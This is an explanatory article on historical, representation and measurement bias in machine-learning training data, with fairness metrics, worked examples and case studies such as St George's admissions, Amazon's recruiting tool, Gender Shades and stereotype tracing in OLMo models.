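# Historical and Representation Bias in Training Data: How They Arise and How Well Pre-processing Corrects Them

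## Historical bias and representation bias defined

Historical bias and representation bias are two faults in training data that can lead a machine-learning model to treat groups of people unequally. Historical bias comes from the world that the data describe. If employers have long paid women less, an accurate payroll file shows lower pay for women, and a model fitted to that file learns the difference. Representation bias comes from gaps in coverage, as when a hospital's dataset contains few women. A dataset can have both faults, and people often call both "biased data", but they need different corrections.

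Training data are past cases from which an algorithm learns a rule. For a lender, each case is someone who took out a loan. The recorded facts about the borrower (income, occupation, debt history) are the features, and the label is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm searches for a function that predicts labels from features with as few errors as possible, and the function it finds is the model. A model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will default", is a classifier. Most classifiers first compute a score, and the lender approves applications that score above a cutoff it chooses.

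*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the decisions involved in creating a dataset. A developer picks a target population (the people the dataset should describe), draws a sample from it, and chooses which features and labels to measure for the people in the sample. The model then makes predictions about a use population, which may not resemble the sample. The framework has seven sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias are in the data. The other four arise in building, testing or using the model, for example when a developer fits one model to groups that needed separate ones.

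### Telling the faults apart

Under this definition, historical bias arises even if the developer samples and measures perfectly, because the world as it is or was leads the model to harmful results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from lending. Discrimination limits the jobs open to a group, so its members earn less and default more often. The lender's records are all correct, but a model trained on them still perpetuates the discrimination.

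Representation bias occurs when the sample under-represents some part of the population and the model then works worse for that part. Suresh and Guttag describe several ways this can happen. The target population may differ from the population the model is used on. For example, data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. The sampling may also be uneven, which statisticians call sampling bias. A hospital, for instance, may have records of an infectious disease only for people ill enough to come in for screening. Whether a person is missing from the data can also depend on the outcome to be predicted, which makes the gap harder to repair. Finally, a group may be small. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, even a flawless sample gives the algorithm little data about them.

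Measurement bias is easy to confuse with historical bias. Features and labels are mostly proxies for things that can't be observed directly, such as a credit score for creditworthiness or an arrest for a crime. Measurement bias arises when a proxy is less accurate for one group than for another. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of using "days worked in the past three years" as a proxy for job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. In the lending case, the low incomes were real and led to defaults, whereas here the data show a drop in job stability that didn't happen.

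So a better measure would remove measurement bias and leave historical bias where it was. Unfortunately the data alone often cannot reveal which of the two is present. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes a generator of artificial datasets, built with four co-authors, in which a person gets a positive label if an underlying score exceeds a threshold. Historical bias on the label subtracts an amount β<sub>h</sub> from the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group, and measurement bias subtracts an amount β<sub>m</sub>. Put together, in simplified form,

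recorded score = M − (β<sub>h</sub> + β<sub>m</sub>) × G + noise,

where M is the score that the person's resources and circumstances would otherwise produce, and G is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Only the sum of the two amounts affects the labels. Adriaensen and colleagues, who adapted the generator for their own experiments, note the equivalence and merge the two into a single parameter. Representation bias can leave a similar trace. If a dataset happens to include mainly the low earners of some group, group and income will be correlated in it much as they would be after decades of discrimination. To know which fault is present, one has to know how the records came about.

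Calling data historically biased also requires a moral premise, because Baumann defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive attribute (a characteristic such as sex, race or age) that in principle should not exist. No statistical test can settle whether the dependence should exist. People who take recorded differences between groups as legitimate grounds for unequal treatment will find nothing wrong with the lender's file, while people who believe that the groups had equal potential, and that unfair treatment produced the difference, will call the same file biased.

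### Why more data helps one model and not another

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why the distinction matters in practice. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records, but it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the model has seen too few examples, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it, and its performance for women improves. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés labelled with human ratings of suitability. The model rates far fewer women than men as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

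In the heart-attack case, the labels were correct but there were too few examples of women, so each new record helped the algorithm learn what a heart attack looks like in a woman's chart. In the hiring case, the labels themselves were biased. Suppose the raters call 50% of able men suitable but only 30% of equally able women. With 200 women in the dataset, the recorded share might range from about 24% to 36% by chance. With 20,000, it will fall within a percentage point of 30%. Adding data reduces the random error but not the raters' prejudice, so the model learns that prejudice more precisely.

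In the framework's terms, the ratings went wrong at the measuring step. Collecting more data changes the sampling step, but the same raters still score every new résumé. Suresh and Guttag class human ratings of this kind as a source of measurement bias, although the raters' prejudice may have a long history. A remedy has to change how the ratings are produced or find a better label.

Like any correction that works through the sample, the heart-attack repair depends on the features and labels being acceptable. If doctors had overlooked heart attacks in women, the records would have listed those women as healthy, and adding more records of the same kind would have trained the model to miss their heart attacks too. This is plausible, as Suresh and Guttag cite research on gender and racial disparities in the diagnosis of conditions that involve pain.

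A larger sample drawn in the same way does not correct historical bias, because it reflects the same injustices, only more precisely. A sample that deliberately departs from reality might work better, and Suresh and Guttag suggest over- or under-sampling some cases so that the dataset no longer shows the unwanted pattern. Several pre-processing corrections are based on this idea.

### Measuring the gap between groups

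To tell whether a correction worked, a developer needs to measure the inequality. The table below compares two ways an invented lender could choose among 100 applicants in each of two groups. With one cutoff, the lender approves everyone above the same score. With equal quotas, it approves the 45 highest-scoring people in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
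| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| One cutoff: approved | 60 | 30 |
| One cutoff: approved and would repay | 54 | 27 |
| Equal quotas: approved | 45 | 45 |
| Equal quotas: approved and would repay | 42 | 30 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the positive label, which is 60% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The selection rate is the share that receives a positive prediction from the model. The selection rates are 60% and 30% under a single cutoff, and 45% for both groups under equal quotas. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates, so the quotas satisfy it and the single cutoff misses it by 30 percentage points. Some auditors instead use the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.5 under the single cutoff, and treat anything below 0.8 as a warning, based on a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

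The false negative rate looks only at people who deserve a positive prediction and counts the share whom the model misses. Under one cutoff the lender turns away 6 of the 60 people in group 1 who would repay, and 3 of the 30 in group 2, which is 10% in both. The true positive rate is the remainder, 90%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion of equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates:

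Pr(approved | would repay, group 1) = Pr(approved | would repay, group 2).

The single cutoff meets it exactly, but the quotas do not, because they reject 18 of the 60 good borrowers in group 1 (a false negative rate of 30%) and none in group 2. The two decision rules therefore rank in opposite order depending on the measure.

The conflict comes from the difference in base rates. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the share who would default times the false positive rate (the proportion of defaulters whom the lender approves by mistake). If the true positive rates are equal, the lender can match the selection rates only by approving more defaulters in the group with the lower base rate. To approve 60 people in group 2 while keeping its 90% true positive rate, the lender would have to approve 33 people who will not repay, compared with 6 in group 1.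 Equalized odds, a stricter criterion, also requires equal false positive rates. With unequal base rates, a model that meets it can satisfy demographic parity only if it approves defaulters as readily as repayers, which makes it worthless as a predictor.

Hardt and colleagues regard this as a flaw in demographic parity. A perfect predictor would approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other, which violates demographic parity, but they think it can hardly be considered discriminatory because it matches the actual outcomes. They also object that demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can easily happen when there is little training data on one group. A model with severe representation bias can therefore satisfy demographic parity.

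The argument for equal opportunity is strong when the label is a fact, such as repayment, but much weaker when it is somebody's opinion. A hiring model that reproduced the raters' judgments perfectly would have a false negative rate of zero for both sexes, so it would satisfy equal opportunity while passing on all of the raters' prejudice. Demographic parity would show the gap because it doesn't use the label. Which measure to trust therefore depends on what one believes about the data. The choice is even harder with historical bias, because then even a correctly recorded label reflects the injustice.

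Both measures remain in standard use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) says that audits usually compute one of them as a single figure and compare it with a fixed threshold, and criticises this practice for ignoring chance variation in small groups. In the table, for example, Group 2 has only 30 people who would repay, so each additional one the lender turns away raises the group's false negative rate by more than three percentage points.

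### Correcting before, during or after training

Developers can try to reduce bias at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting, which makes some records count for more than others. In-processing changes the training process, typically by adding a fairness requirement to the objective the algorithm optimises. Post-processing adjusts only the model's outputs, often by using a different cutoff for each group.

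The choice between pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing often depends on what a person can access. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) recommends pre-processing for people who have the training data but not necessarily the model, such as anyone who prepares a dataset for others. In-processing requires control over training. Post-processing suits a buyer of a finished model who can see only its predictions.

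Researchers have paid most attention to in-processing. Of 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with 70 combining types of method. Programmers show the same order of preference, though the evidence is thinner. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used any of 13 software libraries for detecting or correcting bias. Of the 1,885 candidates they found, 204 actually used one. About 71% of these were tutorials or explorations, and only 60 addressed a practical task such as credit approval.

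Of the corrections used in those 60 projects, 44.8% were in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing. All the pre-processing corrections were either resampling methods, in which Das and colleagues include reweighting, or feature transformations; no project changed the labels. The percentages are consistent with a total of only 29 uses (13, 11 and 5), so two or three projects could reverse the order of the top two. The search covered only public Python code, and banks or hospitals may use quite different corrections in their own systems.

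## How past prejudice enters records and labels

The raters in the hiring example introduced their own prejudice into the data. More often, a developer reuses records that other people made for other purposes, such as admission decisions, payrolls and news archives, and the prejudice in those records becomes part of the training data.

### Past decisions as labels

A label such as "hired" or "admitted" depends on the person who decided as well as the person who applied. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau that wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs. The bureau counts a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. But companies had systematically favoured white men for senior board positions, so a model that predicts success in this sense will favour them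 too.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a system of this kind in the 1970s. Its assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone, and Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted a program to do that work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors screened applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. He hoped to save time and make the screening more consistent. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

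The application form for St George's Medical School did not ask about race, so the screening program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister said that the school accepted the finding and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

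Franglen wrote his rules by hand, whereas a modern developer would have an algorithm find them. But he tested them as a modern developer would, by how well they reproduced past decisions, so every prejudiced rejection counted as a correct answer. If the assessors had been rejecting 60 of every 2,000 applicants out of prejudice, a program that treated those 60 fairly would have agreed with the assessors about three percentage points less often than one that copied the prejudice, and so would have scored worse.

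The make-up of the student body did not reveal the bias either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but *A Blot on the Profession* points out that such percentages mean little without the share among applicants. Nobody knew that share because the application form did not ask about race, so the commission recommended adding the question.

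Amazon's recruiting tool is a better-known case, though its cause is less clear. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Dastin (2018) reported from interviews with five people familiar with the project that the résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men (*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The system marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that the models would sort candidates by sex in other ways.

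A shortage of women's résumés, which people often blame, would not by itself have caused Amazon's models to penalize the word "women's." Suppose that 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. The word would then have predicted nothing about hiring, and a model trained on hiring decisions would not have learned to penalize it, except by chance in so small a group. A systematic penalty requires either that Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men with similar résumés, which is historical bias, or that the models favored résumés resembling the typical past applicant's, in which case the shortage would have mattered a great deal. Dastin does not state what the models were trained to predict, so the case doesn't clearly illustrate either problem.

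The project failed partly because of sex bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Features that record an unequal past

Features can reflect past injustice even when the label is sound. Kamiran and Calders cite official US figures that put women's earnings at 62% of men's in 1970 and 80% in 2004. Suppose men in some job earn $40,000 and women earn 80% of that, or $32,000. A lender that approves anyone earning at least $35,000 would accept all the men and refuse all the women, even though it applied the same rule to everyone and used accurate figures.

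Whether the pay figure is a faulty measurement depends on its use. The lender wants to know how much money the applicant has for repayments, and the woman does have less. But an employer who treats a candidate's last salary as a sign of ability will underrate her, because she was paid less for the same work. The same pay data therefore introduces historical bias into the lender's model and measurement bias into the employer's.

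A past decision can also affect later datasets. When a lender refuses an applicant, the refusal may become a label in that year's data. Some years later it affects a feature, because a person who could not borrow has no record of repaying. If a model treats a short credit history as a risk, the old refusal then disadvantages the same person a second time.

Prejudice can also work through a feature that nobody recorded. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage if the borrower lost their job. The bank can't observe this, but if family support is correlated with ethnicity, an algorithm with access to ethnicity will use ethnicity as a substitute. The predictions become more accurate and the bank earns more. Kamiran and Calders still call the practice ethically and legally unacceptable, because the bank turns down an individual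 based on a group average.

### Stereotypes in text and images

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the text supplies the labels without a separate label column. If writers habitually put "nurse" near "she", the model learns to do the same.

Researchers measured this effect in word embeddings before large language models existed. An embedding represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and words that writers use in similar contexts get vectors that lie close together. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, analysed embeddings of American English that other researchers had trained separately on the text of each decade of the twentieth century. They averaged the vectors of words for men into one group vector,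 did the same for women, and measured how far each occupation lay from the two:

bias = distance to men's vector − distance to women's vector.

A positive bias value means the occupation lies closer to the words for women. In each decade from 1910 to 1990, this bias correlated with women's share of the occupation in the US census. The scale was also stable across decades, with a bias of −0.05 consistently corresponding to a workforce about 12% female. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average bias moved steadily towards zero as women's share of these occupations grew.

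Garg and colleagues tested whether the gender bias in word vectors reflected more than women's actual share of each occupation. They used crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. In vectors from Google News text, these ratings explained 66% of the variation in bias between occupations, and women's share of the jobs explained 41%. When both went into the same regression, only the ratings remained statistically significant. The text had evidently preserved beliefs about who does a job as well as the facts. The raters may not have been typical of the US population, but that would more likely weaken the match between ratings and vectors than create it.

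Tracing a stereotype from training data into a modern language model requires access to the data, which most companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI has made the data for its OLMo models public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo 7B, and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The average split between genders was about 75 to 25, and women's share was lower than in US employment. When the model wrote its own text about these occupations, the average split widened to about 85 to 15.

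Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, traced individual stereotypes in the later OLMo 2 models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another that replaces "lazy" with "diligent". In a sample of the pre-training text they measured how strongly "Italy" went with each adjective, using pointwise mutual information:

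PMI(u, v) = log<sub>2</sub> [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ].

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they appear within 40 words of each other. The PMI is 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they do so twice as often. Subtracting the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy" measures how much more strongly the corpus associates "Italy" with the stereotype "lazy" than with "diligent".

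Before training, the model's preferences were unrelated to how far the corpus leaned towards the stereotyped sentence in each pair. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence more strongly where the corpus leaned further towards it, even after Yahia and colleagues controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The smallest OLMo 2 model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 46% of pairs at the start and 58% after 20,000 steps. The rise was steepest within the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages of training changed the overall score little.

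These results are correlations, and the corpus isn't the only thing that affects a model's scores. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that shared the same training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. Their overall scores on one benchmark differed by at most four percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so a 19-point gap is a difference of 14 pairs.

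Other work has found a looser connection between word counts in the training data and model behaviour. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied models that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian, languages in which many words for people have a masculine and a feminine form. Masculine forms dominated the training data, and when the models used a masculine form, it was usually the more common one for that word (221 of 243 cases in Spanish). Overall, though, none of the models closely followed the balance of masculine and feminine forms for each word in the data.

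In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations without giving their gender. After all the stages that follow pre-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model. The researchers looked for an explanation in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, the first of these stages. They found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Women became more common in the model's stories across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs they do persisted. Word counts therefore seem to be a fair guide to the stereotypes a model picks up in pre-training but a poor guide to the finished model's behavior.

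There is less evidence on images, but their captions can also contain stereotypes. Thaler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Seshadri and others that found correlations between biased training captions and the pictures an image generator produced.

### Annotators' own judgements

If a dataset has no recorded outcome to predict, developers often pay people to label it. These annotators can introduce measurement bias, as the résumé raters did.

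Kamiran and Calders describe how an annotator's habits can look like a difference between groups. In their example, researchers survey hospital patients, with each researcher covering a different region, and must answer vague questions such as whether a patient is anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven sees anxiety more readily than the others, patients there will appear more anxious in the data. No analysis of the data can separate the researcher's effect from the region's, because each region had only one researcher. If the team had assigned patients to researchers at random, a researcher who found anxiety unusually often would have stood out.

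Random assignment doesn't help if all the annotators share a prejudice. Their labels will agree, and developers who take agreement as a sign of quality will be reassured, much as the administrators at St George's were.

Some annotators write text instead of choosing labels. For SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, crowd workers wrote one sentence of each pair. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) compared SNLI with versions written by language models instead. In both the human and model versions, words for men tended to occur with words about violence, work and physical activity. In the human version, these included "wrestling", "poker" and "suits". Replacing the crowd workers with a language model did not produce a neutral annotator, which is to be expected because language models learn their associations from text that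 people wrote.

### Health costs as a measure of need

A label can be faulty even when the records are accurate and no prejudiced official chose the outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as a feature, and it predicted treatment costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. Yet at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

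One can blame the unequal spending for this result. If the health system had spent the same on equally sick people, cost would have been a reasonable proxy for need, and the algorithm would not have disadvantaged Black patients in this way. In that sense the bias is historical, because the cost records are accurate but the spending was unjust.

But the health systems wanted to find patients who needed care, and the developer had chosen to predict cost. Cost was a less accurate measure of need for Black patients, which is measurement bias. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by training new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

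Both explanations are true, but they are useful to different people. A developer can't change what a health system spent in earlier years but can change the label, so it makes sense to treat the case as measurement bias when correcting a dataset. The new label can still reflect that history, however. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so if doctors overlook illness more often in one group, the count will also understate that group's need.

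### Three explanations for the same gap

A lender's file might mark 600 of 1,000 men as good borrowers, but only 300 of 1,000 women. This gap could have arisen in three ways. First, only 300 women may have repaid their loans, because discrimination had kept women's wages low. Second, 600 women may have repaid, but the lender credited half of those repayments to husbands who shared the account. Third, "good borrower" may have been a loan officer's opinion, formed before anyone had repaid anything, and the officer approved 600 men but only 300 women, though the women were equally sound.

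| What happened | Question to ask | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome truly differs because of past injustice | Would the gap remain if someone measured the outcome again without error? | A more accurate measurement for a sample from each group |
| Someone misrecorded the outcome | Do the records miss or invent outcomes more often in one group? | A second, independent record of the same events |
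| The outcome was a prejudiced decision | Would the decision have changed if only the person's group had been different? | Matched applications, or the information the decision-makers saw |

Even when a difference between groups is real, the law may forbid a model from using it. Kamiran and Calders note that male drivers have more accidents, but in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less than men.

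Misrecording often comes from unequal scrutiny. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that monitors one factory more closely than another and so finds more errors there. The same problem arises in police records when officers patrol some districts more heavily than others.

The most direct evidence of prejudiced decisions comes from an experiment described in *Beyond unconscious bias* (Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel, 2025). About thirty years earlier, two researchers, Esmail and Everington, had sent British hospitals pairs of equivalent fictitious CVs, one with an English name and one with an Asian name. Of 23 posts, hospitals shortlisted neither candidate for 11, both for 6, and only the candidate with the English name for 6. They never shortlisted only the candidate with the Asian name. If names had made no difference, all six split decisions would have gone the same way about 3%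 of the time. The sample is small, but a difference in qualifications cannot explain the result because the CVs were equivalent.

Existing records sometimes come close to such an experiment. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Ethnic minority applicants were less likely to get in, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. After adjustment for educational and some other factors, they were still 1.46 times less likely to get a place. Whether applicants had a European surname was a better guide to who got in than their ethnic origin was. If the gap had come from some unrecorded difference between white and minority applicants, ethnic origin should have been the better predictor. Selectors reacting to the names would produce the pattern the study found.

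The same study shows that a single gap can have several causes. Adjusting for qualifications isolates the part of the gap caused by the selectors, but it assumes the qualifications themselves are fair. If minority applicants had weaker qualifications because they had gone to worse schools, the adjustment hides that earlier injustice, and the data on applicants can't show whether this happened.

In the survey example, any correction would need an assumption, which Kamiran and Calders state openly. They judge it more likely that the researchers labelled patients differently than that patients in different regions really differed, and they describe this as knowledge the analyst brings to the data. Decisions present a further obstacle. St George's had no record of how the applicants it rejected would have done as medical students, so even a perfect copy of its files could not have shown which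 of them it should have admitted.

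## How collection and sampling leave people out

People can go missing from a dataset at many points. A developer may define the target population for a different place or time from the one in which the model will be used, or pick a source that covers some people poorly. Some of the people the source does cover will not respond. An organisation may record outcomes only for people it has already selected, as St George's did, and a cleaning program may delete some of the remaining records. A group that is small in the population will also be small in the dataset, even if nobody drops out.

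The inclusion rate is the fraction of a group's members who end up in the dataset. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the target population and has an inclusion rate r, while everyone else has an inclusion rate q. The group's share of the sample is then

s = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × q].

If the group makes up 20% of the population and 30% of its members are included, compared with 60% of everyone else, its share of the sample is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.48), or 11.1%. The table follows such a group through an invented survey.

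| | Group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| On the contact list | 1,200 (60%) | 6,000 (75%) | 16.7% |
| Responded | 600 (50%) | 4,800 (80%) | 11.1% |

The rates at successive stages multiply, so two moderate differences here together halve the group's inclusion rate. r and q affect the group's share only through their ratio. The group would still make up 11.1% of a survey ten times as large with the same contact list and response rates.

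### Why training favours the majority

Training normally searches for the model with the lowest average error over all the records, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. The average depends on each group's share of the file:

average error = s × (group's error) + (1 − s) × (everyone else's error).

Suppose model A is wrong for 10% of people in both groups, while model B is wrong for 8% of the majority and 20% of the minority. In the survey file, where the minority makes up 11.1% of people, model B's average error is 9.3%, lower than model A's 10%. In the population, where the minority makes up 20%, model B's average error would be 10.4%, higher than model A's. The missing people have therefore changed which model the algorithm selects. A test set taken from the same file would not reveal the problem, because it has the same proportions.

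In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the same weights apply to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a model at each step. They studied software that scores pupils' answers to science questions. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of their data, so those answers had almost no influence on what the model counted as a good answer. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model may mistake fluent speakers' phrasing for knowledge of science, and so underrate English learners who know the material but write differently.

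The gap between groups can then grow larger than it was in the data. Wang and colleagues measure the growth as

amplification = (FP<sub>fluent</sub> − FP<sub>learner</sub>) + (FN<sub>learner</sub> − FN<sub>fluent</sub>),

where FP is the share of all a group's answers that the model wrongly marks as high-scoring, and FN is the share that it wrongly marks as low-scoring. Say human raters give high scores to 30% of fluent pupils and 10% of learners. The model wrongly promotes 4% of the fluent pupils' answers and demotes 3%, while it promotes 1% of the learners' answers and demotes 4%. Its high-score rates are 31% and 7%, so a gap of 20 points has become 24.

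Having a small share of the training data harms a group most when it needs a different prediction rule from the majority and the model cannot learn both. If one rule fits everyone, the majority's records also help the model make predictions for the minority.

### Photographs from a few countries

ImageNet, first released in 2009, is a collection of labelled photographs that many developers have used to train image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced as many of its images as they could to a country. About 45% of those came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. India has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so the sample held more than 80 times as many images per person from the United States as from India. Open Images, a later collection, was less dominated by one country, but 60%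 of the images the researchers could locate came from six countries in North America and Europe.

Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures of subjects such as bridegrooms from their own community. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men as chain mail, a kind of armour. In a comparison across countries, a classifier trained on Open Images recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence and those from Ethiopia and Pakistan much less consistently. The test may understate the problem because the volunteers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so may not have shown the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

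ImageNet's makers built it for research, and Shankar and colleagues point out that problems can arise when others use such a dataset for a different purpose. A target population that suited the original project may be wrong for an app in Hyderabad.

Datasets of faces had similar gaps. IJB-A is a US government test set whose creators tried to make it geographically diverse. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled its 500 people by skin type and found that 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. They assembled a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female.

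| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's average error rate on the parliamentarians was 6.3%. With the same error rate for each group, the average would have been only 2.2% on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people. So an unbalanced test set can hide the errors that an unbalanced training set causes.

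*Gender Shades* cannot show that a shortage of training images caused the errors, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation, since the programs still did worst on darker-skinned women in the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of both skin types. But a general shortage of dark-skinned faces would not explain why Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

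The programs in that test are long out of date, but geographic gaps persist. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) list the estimated origins of images in three collections that researchers have used to test fairness. Africa supplied 3.0% of COCO, 2.8% of FACET and 1.7% of MIAP. The team, at Sony AI, paid people in 81 countries and territories to submit pictures of themselves for a new test set, FHIBE. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, and 44.7% of it comes from Africa. Even so, when the team divided the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, the median combination had only nine images.

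In tests with FHIBE on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and outlining bodies, existing models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

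FHIBE's detailed annotations also helped Xiang and colleagues look for causes of differences in accuracy between groups, and several had no obvious connection with representation. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, largely because women's hairstyles varied more. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a developer could make such a model robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Tests of how well models detect people gave opposite results on FHIBE and FACET about which skin tones a model handled better. For one of the models, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant once Xiang and colleagues compared only images in which most of the body was visible.

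Face detectors can also leave people out, because the makers of many face datasets use one to select images. If the detector misses some kinds of face, people with those faces never enter the dataset. RetinaFace had trouble with baldness, for example, so a dataset assembled with it would probably contain too few bald men. IJB-A avoided this problem because its images were selected without a detector.

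Careful collection is expensive. Sony spent about $758,000 on data vendors and fixed costs, or $74 per published image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Most developers use images that are already on the web.

### Convenient sources and unequal response

Availability bias is the skew that comes from using whatever data are easiest to get. A standard example is Street Bump, an app the city of Boston released in 2012. As residents drove, the app used their phones' motion sensors to detect potholes and GPS to report the locations. Poorer and older residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so their streets would produce fewer reports even if they had just as many potholes. In the data, a road in good repair looked the same as a bad road that nobody with the app had driven along. The city reduced this risk by first giving the app to its own road inspectors,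 who covered every district.

Street Bump collected data only from people who owned a phone, installed the app and switched it on. Unequal participation at any such step can skew a source, even if the source is formally open to everyone. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, but most of its editors are men and few live in rural areas, according to research cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). A small number of editors write most of the content.

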